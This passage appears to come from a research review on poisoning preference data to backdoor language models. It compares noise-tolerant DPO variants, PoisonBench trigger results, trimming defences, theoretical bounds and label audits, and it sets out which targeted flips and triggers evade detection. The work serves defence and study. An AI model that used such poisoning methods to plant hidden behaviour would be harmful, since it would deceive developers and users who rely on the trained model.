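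Dr. DPO did worse than DPO on all three kinds of flip, including random flips, on which it had beaten DPO in its designers' tests. The different measures may explain the discrepancy. Its designers counted how often the model picked the better response, which doesn't penalise a model for exaggerating a correct preference. Candidate-set KL penalises exaggeration as well as error, so part of the 0.082 may be overconfidence in the right answers.

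Exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain the target-policy results. Yang and colleagues also measured how far each model's weights were from the clean model's. The attacker's target was 40.3 away. The reference model is the midpoint between the target and the clean model, so it was about 20 away (calculated here, not reported in the paper). The model trained with DPO ended 30.7 away, and those trained with rDPO and Dr. DPO ended between 54 and 58 away. By this measure, all three methods left the model further from the clean model than skipping preference training would have, and the two noise-tolerant methods left it further away than the attacker's target.

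In the table, Dr. DPO ended almost exactly where DPO did on unaltered labels. This is puzzling because the formulas suggest that Dr. DPO should exaggerate majorities in clean data too. So although the targeted results go in the direction the formulas predict, they do not confirm the whole account.

### Why giving more weight to high-loss pairs has the opposite effect

Whereas Dr. DPO lowers a pair's weight as its loss rises, KLDPO multiplies each pair's loss by

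exp[(loss − average loss) / 0.05], up to a maximum of 10

so a pair whose loss is only 0.12 above the average already gets ten times the normal weight. The labels that the model contradicts come to dominate training.

Suppose all the pairs in a dataset are alike and 70% of the labels favour one answer. DPO settles at a 70% probability for that answer, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 goes to 100%, and KLDPO settles at about 51%. These figures follow from the methods' formulas and are not published results. Under KLDPO, as soon as the model leans towards the majority, the minority's labels have a higher loss and gain enough weight to push it back. This happens whether the majority are honest labellers or attackers, so the model stays close to the reference model, where every pair has the same loss.

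WDPO and regularised DPO more directly penalise the model for moving away from the reference, and the penalty grows with the squared distance. WDPO's penalty is also larger when the model's preferences conflict with more of the labels.

The narrow range of scores for WDPO and KLDPO is therefore less reassuring than it looks. WDPO scored 0.103 under the strongest attack and 0.096 with no attack. These methods limit the attacker's influence by limiting the influence of all feedback. On unaltered labels, WDPO, KLDPO and regularised DPO all ended further from the clean model than DPO did after 30% random flips. A developer who used one of them as a precaution would face this drawback whether or not an attack came. The defence that Yang and colleagues propose did much better than these methods on the highest-impact flips, but it helped against the target-policy flips only with a similar drawback.

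### How far the comparison reaches

Yang and colleagues present the 30% budget as a severe stress test, not as an estimate of what real attackers can do. They also tested budgets from 5% to 30% on three datasets, but without rDPO, Dr. DPO, WDPO or KLDPO. In those runs, a 5% attack did roughly a seventh as much damage to DPO as a 30% attack. Smaller budgets also made the target much harder to hit, and a 5% attack achieved only about a third of the necessary gradient shift. It is unknown whether rDPO and Dr. DPO also multiply this smaller damage.

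Although the budgets for random and chosen flips look equal, the chosen flips also reversed more of the labels that could affect the model. In 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs, both responses had identical features, probably because the network read only the first 256 tokens and some prompts filled that space. Labels on those pairs had no effect on the model. Some random flips fell on these pairs, while the chosen flips avoided them and so reversed about 38% of the labels that mattered. That difference is too small to explain why rDPO went from four times better than DPO to almost four times worse.

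The random-flip scores are averages over ten draws, while the target-policy scores come from one set of flips aimed at one target. Another target or set of features could change the ranking. Candidate-set KL measures distance from the clean model over a list of mostly answers to other people's questions. It does not measure how good or harmful the responses are, so a small shift on chest-pain questions could matter more than a large shift in taste.

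A model with 384 weights also cannot form a separate rule for a rare trigger as easily as a language model can. Yang and colleagues found that targeted flips damaged DPO in a small nonlinear network too, but they again did not test the existing noise-tolerant methods.

### A language model and the clearest pairs

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, used an actual language model, though a small one. (This is a different Yang.) TPO is a training method for cases where users, prompts or preferences change after training. For their poisoning test, Jian and Yang switched off the parts that deal with users and prompts. What remains adds a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the model agrees with a label:

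TPO loss = ℓ(z) + ρ × max(z, 0)

The setting ρ is the share of labels that might be wrong. For a label that the model contradicts, the gradient is the same as DPO's. For a label that it agrees with, the gradient factor is σ(−z) − ρ, which gives TPO the same ceiling as cDPO, a probability of 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.2, an 80% majority among similar pairs would end as a 64% preference, and a majority below 62.5% would leave no preference at all. (The comparison with cDPO and these figures are derivations from the formula.)

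The training data came from short texts that express emotions. The model wrote eight continuations of the first few words of each text, and an automatic scorer, which rewarded mainly fear and, less strongly, anger, picked the best and the worst. Jian and Yang then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels, choosing pairs either at random or by the largest gap between the two scores, which selects the clearest comparisons. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on the result and measured how often it favoured the better response in unaltered test pairs.

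Every method lost accuracy as the share of flips rose. On random flips, rDPO did best, as it did in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. When the clearest pairs were flipped, Dr. DPO did well at low rates, but TPO overtook every other method at higher rates. Jian and Yang plot these accuracies as curves and give the ranking in words, so the gaps are hard to state exactly.

The result for Dr. DPO fits the idea that the outcome depends on whether honest or reversed labels are the majority among clear comparisons. When an attacker has reversed 10% of the labels, many clear comparisons still have honest labels, and Dr. DPO can discount the flips that contradict them. At 40%, the attacker has reversed all the clearest pairs, and the remaining honest labels are mostly on closer comparisons. However, the two attacks differ in that Jian and Yang's attacker looked for large differences in score,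 while the highest-impact flips fell on pairs with large differences in features.

Jian and Yang also chose each method's settings by accuracy on a set of clean validation labels, an advantage that few developers have. For rDPO, the options were assumed error rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. The highest is well below the true rate in the 40% test, which probably hurt rDPO's accuracy on random flips. On targeted flips, the lowest option would have protected it, because rDPO with an assumed rate of 1% is almost the same as DPO. The test could therefore miss the kind of amplification that Yang and colleagues observed when they set the assumed rate to 30%.

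In a separate experiment in the same paper, with the same model and the same kind of data but no flipped labels, Dr. DPO was less accurate than DPO (84.2% against 88.8%). By contrast, the two methods gave nearly the same result in the linear model.

### Twenty-two models and a common phrase

Neither of these experiments used a trigger. Fu and colleagues included attacks with triggers in their benchmark, PoisonBench. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's dialogue data to plant mentions of a brand or a political topic, and 5% of UltraFeedback to lower one quality, such as helpfulness. The trigger was a short everyday question. They used ordinary DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

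The mention attack's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger raised the frequency of the intended mention by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the effect grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter version, then fell to 54 in the largest. The quality attack's effect was more uniform. The trigger lowered helpfulness, as scored by an automatic reward model, by 21 to 58 points, and lowered honesty by at most 12 points.

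Some of the apparent resistance comes from the choice of trigger. With the everyday question, Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla only about 6 percentage points more often than a clean model. With seven other triggers, the increase ranged from 5 to 97 points, and phrases that fit poorly with the surrounding text tended to work best. A model may look safe in the main results only because the trigger used was hard for it to learn.

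The effect also grew faster than the share of poisoned data. According to the curve that Fu and colleagues fitted for Llama-3-8b, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency of Tesla mentions by about four. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. But the same curve gives a frequency of only 0.25% at 1% poison, compared with 4.5% at 3%. If lowering the weight of poisoned labels worked like removing them, a method that halved their weight at 3% would cut the mentions to about a ninth. (This is a calculation from the fitted curve, and no experiment has tested it.)

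To see whether the training method matters, Fu and colleagues repeated the quality attack on Llama-2-7b with four alternatives to DPO. Only rDPO was designed to handle wrong labels. IPO replaces DPO's loss with one that aims for a fixed margin, which limits overfitting. SimPO drops the reference model, and SLiC-HF is another way to train directly on preference pairs. The table shows how many points each poisoned model lost with the trigger present, and how far its score moved from a clean model's, in either direction, without the trigger.

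| Method | Helpfulness lost with trigger | Helpfulness change without trigger | Harmlessness lost with trigger | Harmlessness change without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 | 22.2 | 0.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.6 | 0.3 |

In Fu and colleagues' tests, rDPO's helpfulness fell half a point more than DPO's, but its harmlessness fell three points less, so on average the attack was slightly weaker against rDPO. The correction for random errors made almost no difference to the backdoor. Fu and colleagues still describe rDPO as more vulnerable, despite its noise-tolerant design.

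This result is better for rDPO than the formulas implied, since they predict that rDPO will train the model more strongly than DPO towards any answer whose labels are uncontested. The stronger training may make little difference once the model has learned the trigger through DPO alone. A low assumed error rate would also make the two methods behave alike. With one model and such small differences, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

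IPO weakened both attacks the most. Like TPO, it trains toward a limited margin instead of an ever larger one. Across the three sets of experiments, the methods that held up best against targeted flips were often those that limit how strongly a model can fit any label. Methods that try to identify or compensate for wrong labels had less consistent results.

### Methods that nobody appears to have tested

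A search of preprints found no test of RE-PO, ROPO or Hölder-DPO against backdoors or colluding labellers. These methods are among the most informative to test this way because they adapt to individual labels or labellers.

The controlled tests of RE-PO by Cao and colleagues used synthetic noise, and those of ROPO by Liang and colleagues used random flips.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that extreme outliers lose their influence under Hölder-DPO. This guarantee would help against a scattered flip that clashes with everything else the model has learned. It would help much less against a group of false labels that agree with each other, because the model can fit them until none is an outlier.

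An earlier test came a little closer to simulating an attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) describes R3M, which fits a separate correction to each suspicious label while training the reward model. The paper opens with the example of malicious annotators who mark hate speech as desirable. R3M beat standard training on random flips and on flips from simulated "myopic" and "irrational" labellers. These labellers had poor judgement but were not working towards a particular result.

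Nika and colleagues, whose analysis of injected pairs appeared in an earlier section, list attacks on robust training methods as future work in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025). RE-PO might amplify targeted flips much as rDPO did, because the two methods share a balance point when RE-PO's reliability is fixed. But RE-PO's reliability estimates change during training, which could help or hurt.

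### Damage to the model and signs for the developer

The results cover dampening and amplifying much better than the other two possible outcomes, hiding and flagging. The table compares each method with DPO on the same altered labels.

| Experiment | Outcome | Evidence on whether a developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO, random flips (Yang and colleagues; Jian and Yang) | Dampens the errors | None |
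| rDPO and Dr. DPO, highest-impact and target-policy flips (Yang and colleagues) | Amplifies | None |
| WDPO, KLDPO and regularised DPO, the same flips (Yang and colleagues) | Dampens, at a cost on clean labels | None |
| TPO, clearest pairs, high flip rates (Jian and Yang) | Dampens | Lower accuracy, if the test labels are clean |
| rDPO, trigger (Fu and colleagues) | Little change in the attack | Slightly smaller helpfulness change without the trigger |
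| IPO, trigger (Fu and colleagues) | Dampens | Larger helpfulness change without the trigger |

Only PoisonBench measures concealment directly, by measuring how much an attack changes a model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. The average change was below 1.5 points for all 22 models after the quality attack, and below 3 points for all but one after the mention attack. A developer who tested these models on ordinary prompts would have had little reason to suspect an attack. But a small change doesn't always indicate a skilful attack, because models on which the attack failed also behaved normally.

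rDPO offers a weak hint of hiding. The loss of helpfulness with the trigger was about the same as under DPO, but the change without the trigger fell from 12.3 to 8.9 points. SimPO and SLiC-HF reduced that change just as much without correcting for noise, so the noise correction is probably not the cause. IPO did the reverse. It weakened the attack and left a change of 21 points on ordinary prompts, which a developer could more easily spot.

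Searching the training data for the trigger would not reveal the full extent of a backdoor either. In another PoisonBench experiment, the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. The scores for 2026 and 2027 were 28 and 32, although neither year appeared in the training data.

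All these measurements also rely on clean labels, which a developer under attack may not have. Candidate-set KL and the PoisonBench scores require a model trained on clean labels, and Jian and Yang's accuracy requires clean test pairs. Developers often test on a held-out part of the data they collected instead. If that part also contains the attacker's labels, a model that has learned the attacker's preferences will agree with them, so the more the training method has amplified the attack, the higher the test accuracy may be.

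## Do defences built for adversaries do better, and what do they cost?

The proof behind rDPO covers the average over random label flips and does not limit the damage from any particular set of flips. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, there are about 10^85 ways to flip fifty labels, and an attacker needs to find only one of the most damaging. A guarantee against an adversary has to hold for every set of at most K wrong labels, including one the attacker chose after studying both the data and the defence.

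### Removing the pairs with the most leverage

Yang and colleagues designed two versions of DPO with guarantees of this kind. The first, Trim-K, gives each pair an impact score:

s = β‖v‖

Here v is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses (Δψ in the earlier formulas), and ‖v‖ is its length. In log-linear DPO, a pair's score is how far flipping its label would move the gradient. Flipping the label turns v into −v, which has the same length, so an attacker can't change the score this way. The developer can compute every score before training, without clean labels. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

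Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the K highest-scoring ones a label weight of exp(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ). The highest-scoring pair has rank 1, so it gets the lowest weight. The method behaves like Trim-K when τ is small and like DPO when τ is large.

Both methods can leave the model some distance from the clean one because they discard or weaken honest labels, which biases training even without an attack, and because they may keep some flipped pairs. Yang and colleagues bound the two effects separately. With N pairs in the dataset, the flips that Trim-K misses can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs.

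An illustrative calculation with ten pairs, not taken from a published result, shows the trade-off. All ten pairs concern chest pain, every honest label favours emergency care, and v always points in the same direction. The scores are 1.8, 1.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attacker can flip two labels. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so each honest label pushes towards emergency care by half its pair's score. The table gives the average push.

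| | No flips | Two highest-scoring pairs flipped | Next two pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Soft-Trim-K, K = 2, τ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Trim-K, K = 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The first attack makes DPO push towards the wrong answer, while Trim-K's push towards the right answer stays at 0.05 or above after any two flips. However, Trim-K pushes more weakly than DPO when there is no attack, and the second attack leaves it further than DPO from the clean value of 0.31.

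### What the bound proves

In this example Trim-K's bias is 0.135 and the surviving flips can add 0.125, for a total of 0.26. Two flips can shift DPO by 0.34. But a developer can't calculate the actual bias, because it depends on the honest labels. Yang and colleagues therefore also give a limit that depends only on the scores:

bias ≤ (Kδ + sum of the K highest scores) / N

For the ten pairs this limit is 0.44, which raises the total to 0.57, well above DPO's 0.34. The total exceeds DPO's for any dataset, because the most that K flips can do to DPO is exactly the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and Trim-K's bound contains that term plus two others. A developer therefore can't use the bound they can compute to show that Trim-K is safer than no defence. This conclusion is derived from the published formulas. Yang and colleagues also say that their theorem does not rank the methods.

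A further step converts the gradient error into a distance between models. If the gradient is never wrong by more than Δ, the attacked model's weights end up within Δ/μ of the clean model's, however long training lasts. The constant μ measures how sharply the loss curves, and the proof assumes that training stays within a limited region where μ is above zero. In the experiment described in the previous section, with 384 weights and β = 1, μ could not have exceeded 1/384. A gradient error of 0.1 would then allow a distance of at least 38, almost as far as the attacker's target, which was 40.3 away. (This is also a derivation.)

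Regularisation, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, makes μ larger but adds its own bias. Ordinary DPO already includes some regularisation of this kind. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that the further the attacker's target is from the reference model, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference compared with RLHF.

### Results with 30% of labels flipped

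Yang and colleagues tested their methods on the same flipped labels as the existing ones. The scores are candidate-set KL, so lower is better.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Target-policy flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
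| Soft-Trim-K with regularisation | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The highest-impact attack is the ideal case for Trim-K. The attacker and the defence ranked pairs the same way and used the same K, so Trim-K removed every flipped label. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 48,000 pairs. On unaltered data, when the developer wrongly assumed 48,000 flips, Trim-K also scored 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K scored 0.007.

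On the target-policy flips, both methods did worse than DPO. This attacker chose pairs for the direction of their effect as well as its size, and the 48,000 pairs that Trim-K removed included only 42% of the flipped ones. The other 27,768 flipped pairs stayed in the data, so trimming lowered the share of wrong labels only from 30% to about 25%. It also removed 27,768 correct labels, more than the 20,232 wrong ones it caught.

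Regularisation changed Trim-K's result on the target-policy flips. The combination scored 0.118 and regularisation alone scored 0.130, so most of the improvement over DPO came from regularisation and a little from trimming. WDPO, one of the methods designed for shifts in the data, did better than both, at 0.103. On the highest-impact flips, regularisation made Trim-K four times worse. The better choice depends on the attack, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

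To check whether the impact score mattered, Yang and colleagues removed pairs at random instead and kept the regularisation. Random removal was worse by 0.028 on the highest-impact flips and by 0.009 on the target-policy flips. It was better by 0.009 on unaltered data and by 0.004 on random flips. The score helps against deliberately chosen flips, but the pairs it removes are also more valuable than average when their labels have not been flipped.

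The developer cannot tell from any of this whether an attack took place. Flipping labels does not change the scores, so Trim-K removed the same 48,000 pairs in every test with that K, and only the direction of their labels differed. All of those pairs had wrong labels under the highest-impact attack, as did 42% under the target-policy attack, about 30% with random flips and none when the data were unaltered.

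### Smaller attacks and wrong guesses about K

Most published attacks use budgets far below 30%. Yang and colleagues also ran the target-policy attack with smaller budgets on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. In these runs, they measured the distance from the clean model using only the two responses in each test pair, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | Regularised DPO | Trim-K with regularisation |
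|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the regularised defence left the model at least twice as far from the clean model as DPO did. At 10% it roughly matched DPO on the first dataset and was still worse on the other two, and at 20% it was better on all three. The backdoor attacks in earlier sections needed between 0.5% and 5% of the data, and in that range this defence does more harm than good on average. However, those attacks used triggers, which these tests did not include.

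An average over prompts can also hide a backdoor. For example, if a model differs from the clean one on only one prompt in a thousand, a divergence of 10 on that prompt adds just 0.01 to the average. The theoretical bound is stronger here because it holds for each prompt separately.

The guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of flips. To test wrong guesses, Yang and colleagues fixed the attack at 20% and varied the developer's assumed flip rate from 0% to 32%. Without regularisation, assuming more flips generally made Trim-K worse. On Anthropic's data, the distance rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32%. With regularisation, the choice of K made little difference, and every value did better than DPO.

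They then picked the K that brought the model closest to the clean one on 500 held-out pairs. For the two methods without regularisation, the best K was zero, meaning no defence, in 16 of 18 cases. This selection also relied on a clean model for comparison, and a developer who had one would not need the defence.

The guarantees apply only to log-linear models, because in a neural network the scores go out of date during training. Yang and colleagues tested the methods on a tiny network with eight hidden units and found the same pattern under a 30% attack. Trim-K alone did worse than DPO (0.297 against 0.213), but with regularisation it did better than regularised DPO (0.115 against 0.141). Recomputing the scores every 500 steps improved regularised Trim-K from 0.115 to 0.106.

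### Why thinly covered topics stay exposed

Other theoretical work examines how fast the damage grows with the share of corrupted data. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who inspects the dataset and can rewrite any part of a limited share of the pairs, including the responses as well as the labels. Their method alternates between fitting a reward model and selecting the pairs it fits best, leaving out a share equal to the assumed corruption. Where coverage is incomplete, the method then collects all the reward models that fit the data nearly as well and trains the policy to do well under the least favourable of them. This step, called pessimism, discourages the policy from relying on rewards that the data hardly support.

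How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how much the dataset reveals about each feature that affects the reward. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents. It explains that preference data must cover differences in features, because nobody observes the rewards directly.

The strongest condition, uniform coverage, requires the dataset to vary enough in every direction of the feature space, and ξ measures coverage in the least-covered direction. Under this condition, the bound on performance loss is roughly proportional to the corrupted share of the data. Under two weaker conditions, which mainly require the data to cover what a good policy would do, the bound grows with the square root or the fourth root of that share. Cutting corruption from 16% to 1% would reduce the first bound by a factor of about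 16, the second by a factor of 4 and the third by a factor of 2.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study an attacker who can change labels but not responses. For linear models, they show that the error from corrupted labels grows with √α in general and with α/ξ under uniform coverage, where α is the share of labels corrupted. More data reduces the error from random sampling but does not remove the error from corruption.

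In the earlier chest-pain example, suppose "advises emergency care" is a separate feature and only the sixty chest-pain pairs differ in it, each by one unit. Its coverage, ξ, is then 60/1,000, or 0.06. With 50 flips, α is 0.05, so α/ξ is 0.83, which is the attacker's share of the chest-pain labels. The theorem by Mandal and colleagues for uniform coverage requires ξ to be at least five times the corrupted share, so in this example it would hold for at most 12 corrupted pairs. If a secret trigger appears in no honest pair, the clean data do not cover it and the theorem does not apply. These are derivations from the published conditions. Like the reweighting methods, the theory is weak when the attacker supplies many of the labels for a small group of prompts.

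The bound in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues requires no special defence. Without privacy noise, the method they analyse is ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which for a language model means DPO. Deliberately chosen label flips can badly damage undefended DPO, so a bound that covers it can't be reassuring by itself. The bound can hold despite such damage partly because it includes a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. If the relevant limit is 5, the constant is about 150. Zhou and colleagues say that Mandal and colleagues mistakenly left this factor out of the original proof.

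They also find that DPO needs better data coverage than RLHF with pessimism. Pessimism requires data about the policy the developer hopes to match, while DPO requires data about every policy training might reach, because DPO does not track how uncertain its rewards are.

The same three researchers and a fourth tried to close this gap and go beyond linear models in *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They replace DPO's loss with the squared difference between the label and the model's probability for it, which can never exceed 1, and add a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model. The error again grows with √α, but the proof covers any set of policies that includes a suitable one, neural networks among them. However, the proof assumes a weaker attacker, who can choose the value of a corrupted label but can't concentrate the corruption on one topic, because every label has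 the same chance α of coming from a bad source. With α at 5%, about three of the sixty chest-pain labels would be open to corruption, rather than fifty.

These theories also have practical limits. Under one of its weaker coverage conditions, the proof by Mandal and colleagues requires a dataset that grows with the fifth power of the number of features. For 384 features, that factor alone is about 8 trillion. They tested their methods in a simulated grid world and left the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

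### When privacy noise helps the attacker

Labels can reveal personal views, and one way to protect labellers is to reverse each label with a known probability p before the developer sees it. The developer then corrects for the reversals as rDPO does. Zhou and colleagues show that the part of the error bound that comes from an attack is the same as without privacy if the attacker changes labels before this noise is added, but grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p) if the attacker changes them afterwards. At p = 0.3, that factor is 2.5.

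The correction enlarges every label's effect to make up for the noise, which weakens the honest labels. Labels that the attacker wrote after the noise stage have not been weakened, so the correction makes them too strong. If the labeller's own device adds the noise, a malicious labeller could skip that step and gain the same extra influence.

The proof gives upper limits on the damage, and Zhou and colleagues only conjecture that the gap between the two orders is unavoidable. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on synthetic financial advice, and rDPO did better when the corruption came first. But they corrupted pairs at random, and the other order left more wrong labels in the data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

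### Keeping the data apart

A developer can also limit how many stages of training any one source of data affects. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective against their attack, because the planted responses closely resemble the originals. They report that the attack becomes weaker if the developer trains the reward model and fine-tunes the language model on different data. In their main experiments, one poisoned dataset was used for both, and planted responses made up 2.3% or 5.1% of the fine-tuning examples. Without those examples, the language model would rarely write the responses that the corrupted reward model favours.

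The earlier attacks give mixed support for this, because Sanderson and colleagues had to poison both stages, while Rando and Tramèr did not. Separation also offers little protection with DPO, where poisoned preference pairs alone can plant a strong backdoor. It requires a second data source that the same attacker can't reach.

An ensemble combines the scores that several reward models give each response. If all the models train on the same poisoned labels, they can all learn the same backdoor, so their agreement is little evidence that the scores are right. Training them on separate parts of the data allows a form of certified training, which provides a proof that a given number of changes to the data cannot alter a particular result.

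Suppose a developer divides 100,000 pairs into 100 parts, keeps all of each labeller's work in one part, and trains a reward model on each. If 80 of the 100 models prefer the advice to seek emergency care, an attacker would have to turn 30 of them to force a tie. Up to 29 malicious labellers could therefore not change the outcome, however many labels each of them supplied. If the developer instead spread pairs over the parts at random, the proof would cover only 29 altered pairs. An attacker with 500 would have about five in every part. (These figures are illustrative, not published results.)

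Voting works less well on rare topics. If 60 chest-pain pairs are divided among 100 models, many models get none, and their votes on chest pain carry little information. The vote also does not show why a model disagreed. A model in the minority may have learned from an attacker, from careless labellers, or from the only doctors in the dataset.

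## Which audits separate coordinated labels from random errors?

A single wrong label doesn't show whether the labeller was tired or following a plan, so audits have to compare many labels. Coordinated errors, unlike random ones, have something in common, such as a topic, a source or an effect on the trained model. The audits that need the least extra work look for this common element in records that training already produces. Others require labels from trusted reviewers, access to the model's internal activations, or extra training runs. Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not published results.

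### Loss, margin and weight histories

A noise-tolerant method must compute losses, margins or label weights, which give the developer a rough suspicion score for every label without extra computation. An isolated random flip on a clear pair is usually recognisable from how these values change during training. As the model learns from the honest labels on similar prompts, the flip's margin turns negative, its loss rises, and its weight falls under any method that discounts disagreement. If training continues long enough, the model may memorise the flip and the margin may recover, so the history of these values is more informative than the final value.

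When coordinated labels outnumber honest ones, the honest labels lose weight during training instead. In the chest-pain example, an attacker reversed 50 of 60 labels, so the ten honest labels lose weight. A developer who deletes every low-weight label would remove the last evidence against the attack.

A safer audit checks how the low-weight labels are distributed across topics. If errors are random and 5% of labels are wrong, about three of the sixty chest-pain labels should have a low weight, with a similar share in other topics. Ten or more out of sixty would occur by chance in fewer than one topic in a thousand. From such a cluster, the developer can learn which topic to examine, but not which labels are wrong.

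In RW-DPO's language-model tests, at least half of the labels flagged by its weights were correct, so a single flag is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

An attacker can avoid leaving a cluster by using a trigger that no honest prompt contains. The warning sign is then that the model's predictions match some labels unusually early in training, because models often learn a backdoor faster than the rest of the task.

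### Filters that look for early agreement

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use early agreement to filter training data for image classifiers. Their method, Harvey, first trains an ordinary model and selects the half of the images with the lowest loss. It then trains a new model on that half while making it unlearn the other half, and repeats the selection for twenty rounds. The final model learns the backdoor well and little else. Harvey treats an image as poisoned if this model gives its label a probability above one half, then uses a model from the first round to recover some of the clean images wrongly flagged.

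Zhao and Wressnegger tested Harvey on CIFAR-10, usually with 10% of the images poisoned. Across six attacks on one standard network, it caught between 98.5% and 100% of the poisoned images. Only 56–75% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so discarding them all would also have removed many clean images.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, reports attacks that defeat Harvey. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a stealthier attack, Adaptive Blend, still succeeded 75% of the time after Harvey had filtered the data. The paper's new method, ABCS, measures how uncertain the model is about each image in every pass over the data, then trains a fresh model on the images with above-average uncertainty across those passes. This reduced Adaptive Blend's success rate to 5.7%. Across eight attacks, ABCS kept 54–58%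 of the images, and at most 0.54% of those it kept were poisoned.

ABCS also did fairly well in a small test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. After filtering, a backdoor triggered by a rare word succeeded 4.9% of the time, and one triggered by sentence structure 12.7%. The method is weaker when there is less poison to learn from. With 1% of the images poisoned, the gap between poisoned and clean images narrowed and a few more poisoned ones got through, although attacks still succeeded less than 5% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can also poison the images that are hardest for a model to classify, which raised Adaptive Blend's success rate to 11.7%.

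ABCS is limited as an audit because its cut-off is an average. It discards a large share of the data whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so the discarded data are not evidence of an attack.

Both methods are harder to apply to preference data because each pair has only two possible answers. A model with no information about a pair gives each answer a probability of 50%, compared with 10% for each of ten image classes, so Harvey's threshold of one half would be much less useful for separating labels. ABCS's uncertainty score ignores the label, so a backdoor pair that the model has learned, with a margin of 3, would get the same score as a random flip with a margin of −3, where the model strongly favors the other answer. ABCS might remove both pairs, but the developer could not tell from the score which one was the backdoor.

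Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested detectors on preference data, though for image generators. Their attacker contributes pairs of images and leaves the labelling to honest annotators. One image in each pair contains changes too small for most people to notice, which make the system's image encoder detect a concept that is not visible. The other image is worse, so annotators usually prefer the altered one. The attacker might, for example, want the generator to add strawberries whenever someone asks for fruit.

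Two of the detectors used a reward model trained on clean data. One flagged pairs whose preferred image had a low score, and the other flagged pairs whose preferred image scored little or no higher than the rejected one. Their AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.67. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, the first detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the second caught 4.5%, slightly fewer than random flagging would catch. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data in their main experiments. At that rate, the first detector would flag about 17 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones in every 10,000.

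### Checking labellers against trusted answers

A developer can hide test questions with known answers among a labeller's tasks, or ask trusted reviewers to relabel a sample of finished work. If a labeller gets 3% of items wrong, 50 random checks will find at least one error 78% of the time (1 − 0.97^50).

However, one error in fifty is not evidence of an attack, since an honest labeller with a 10% error rate would make about five. If a developer ranks labellers by error rate alone, a selective attacker will often appear more accurate than an honest worker.

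The location of the errors is more useful. An attacker might reverse every chest-pain label and get everything else right. If chest pain makes up 6% of the dataset, 50 random checks will find three errors on average, the same as for an honest labeller who is wrong 6% of the time. But if the developer sets aside ten of the checks for chest-pain pairs, the attacker will fail all ten, while the honest labeller will rarely fail more than two. With the same number of checks, deliberately spreading them over topics is much better at exposing a concentrated attack than drawing them at random.

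This works only if the developer thinks to check the right topic. If the attack depends on a secret trigger, the developer's test questions will not contain it, so even 5,000 of them would miss the attack. Relabelling finished work is better here because the sample can include pairs with the trigger. Colluding workers can also spot a test question by comparing the questions they received and finding one that many of them share.

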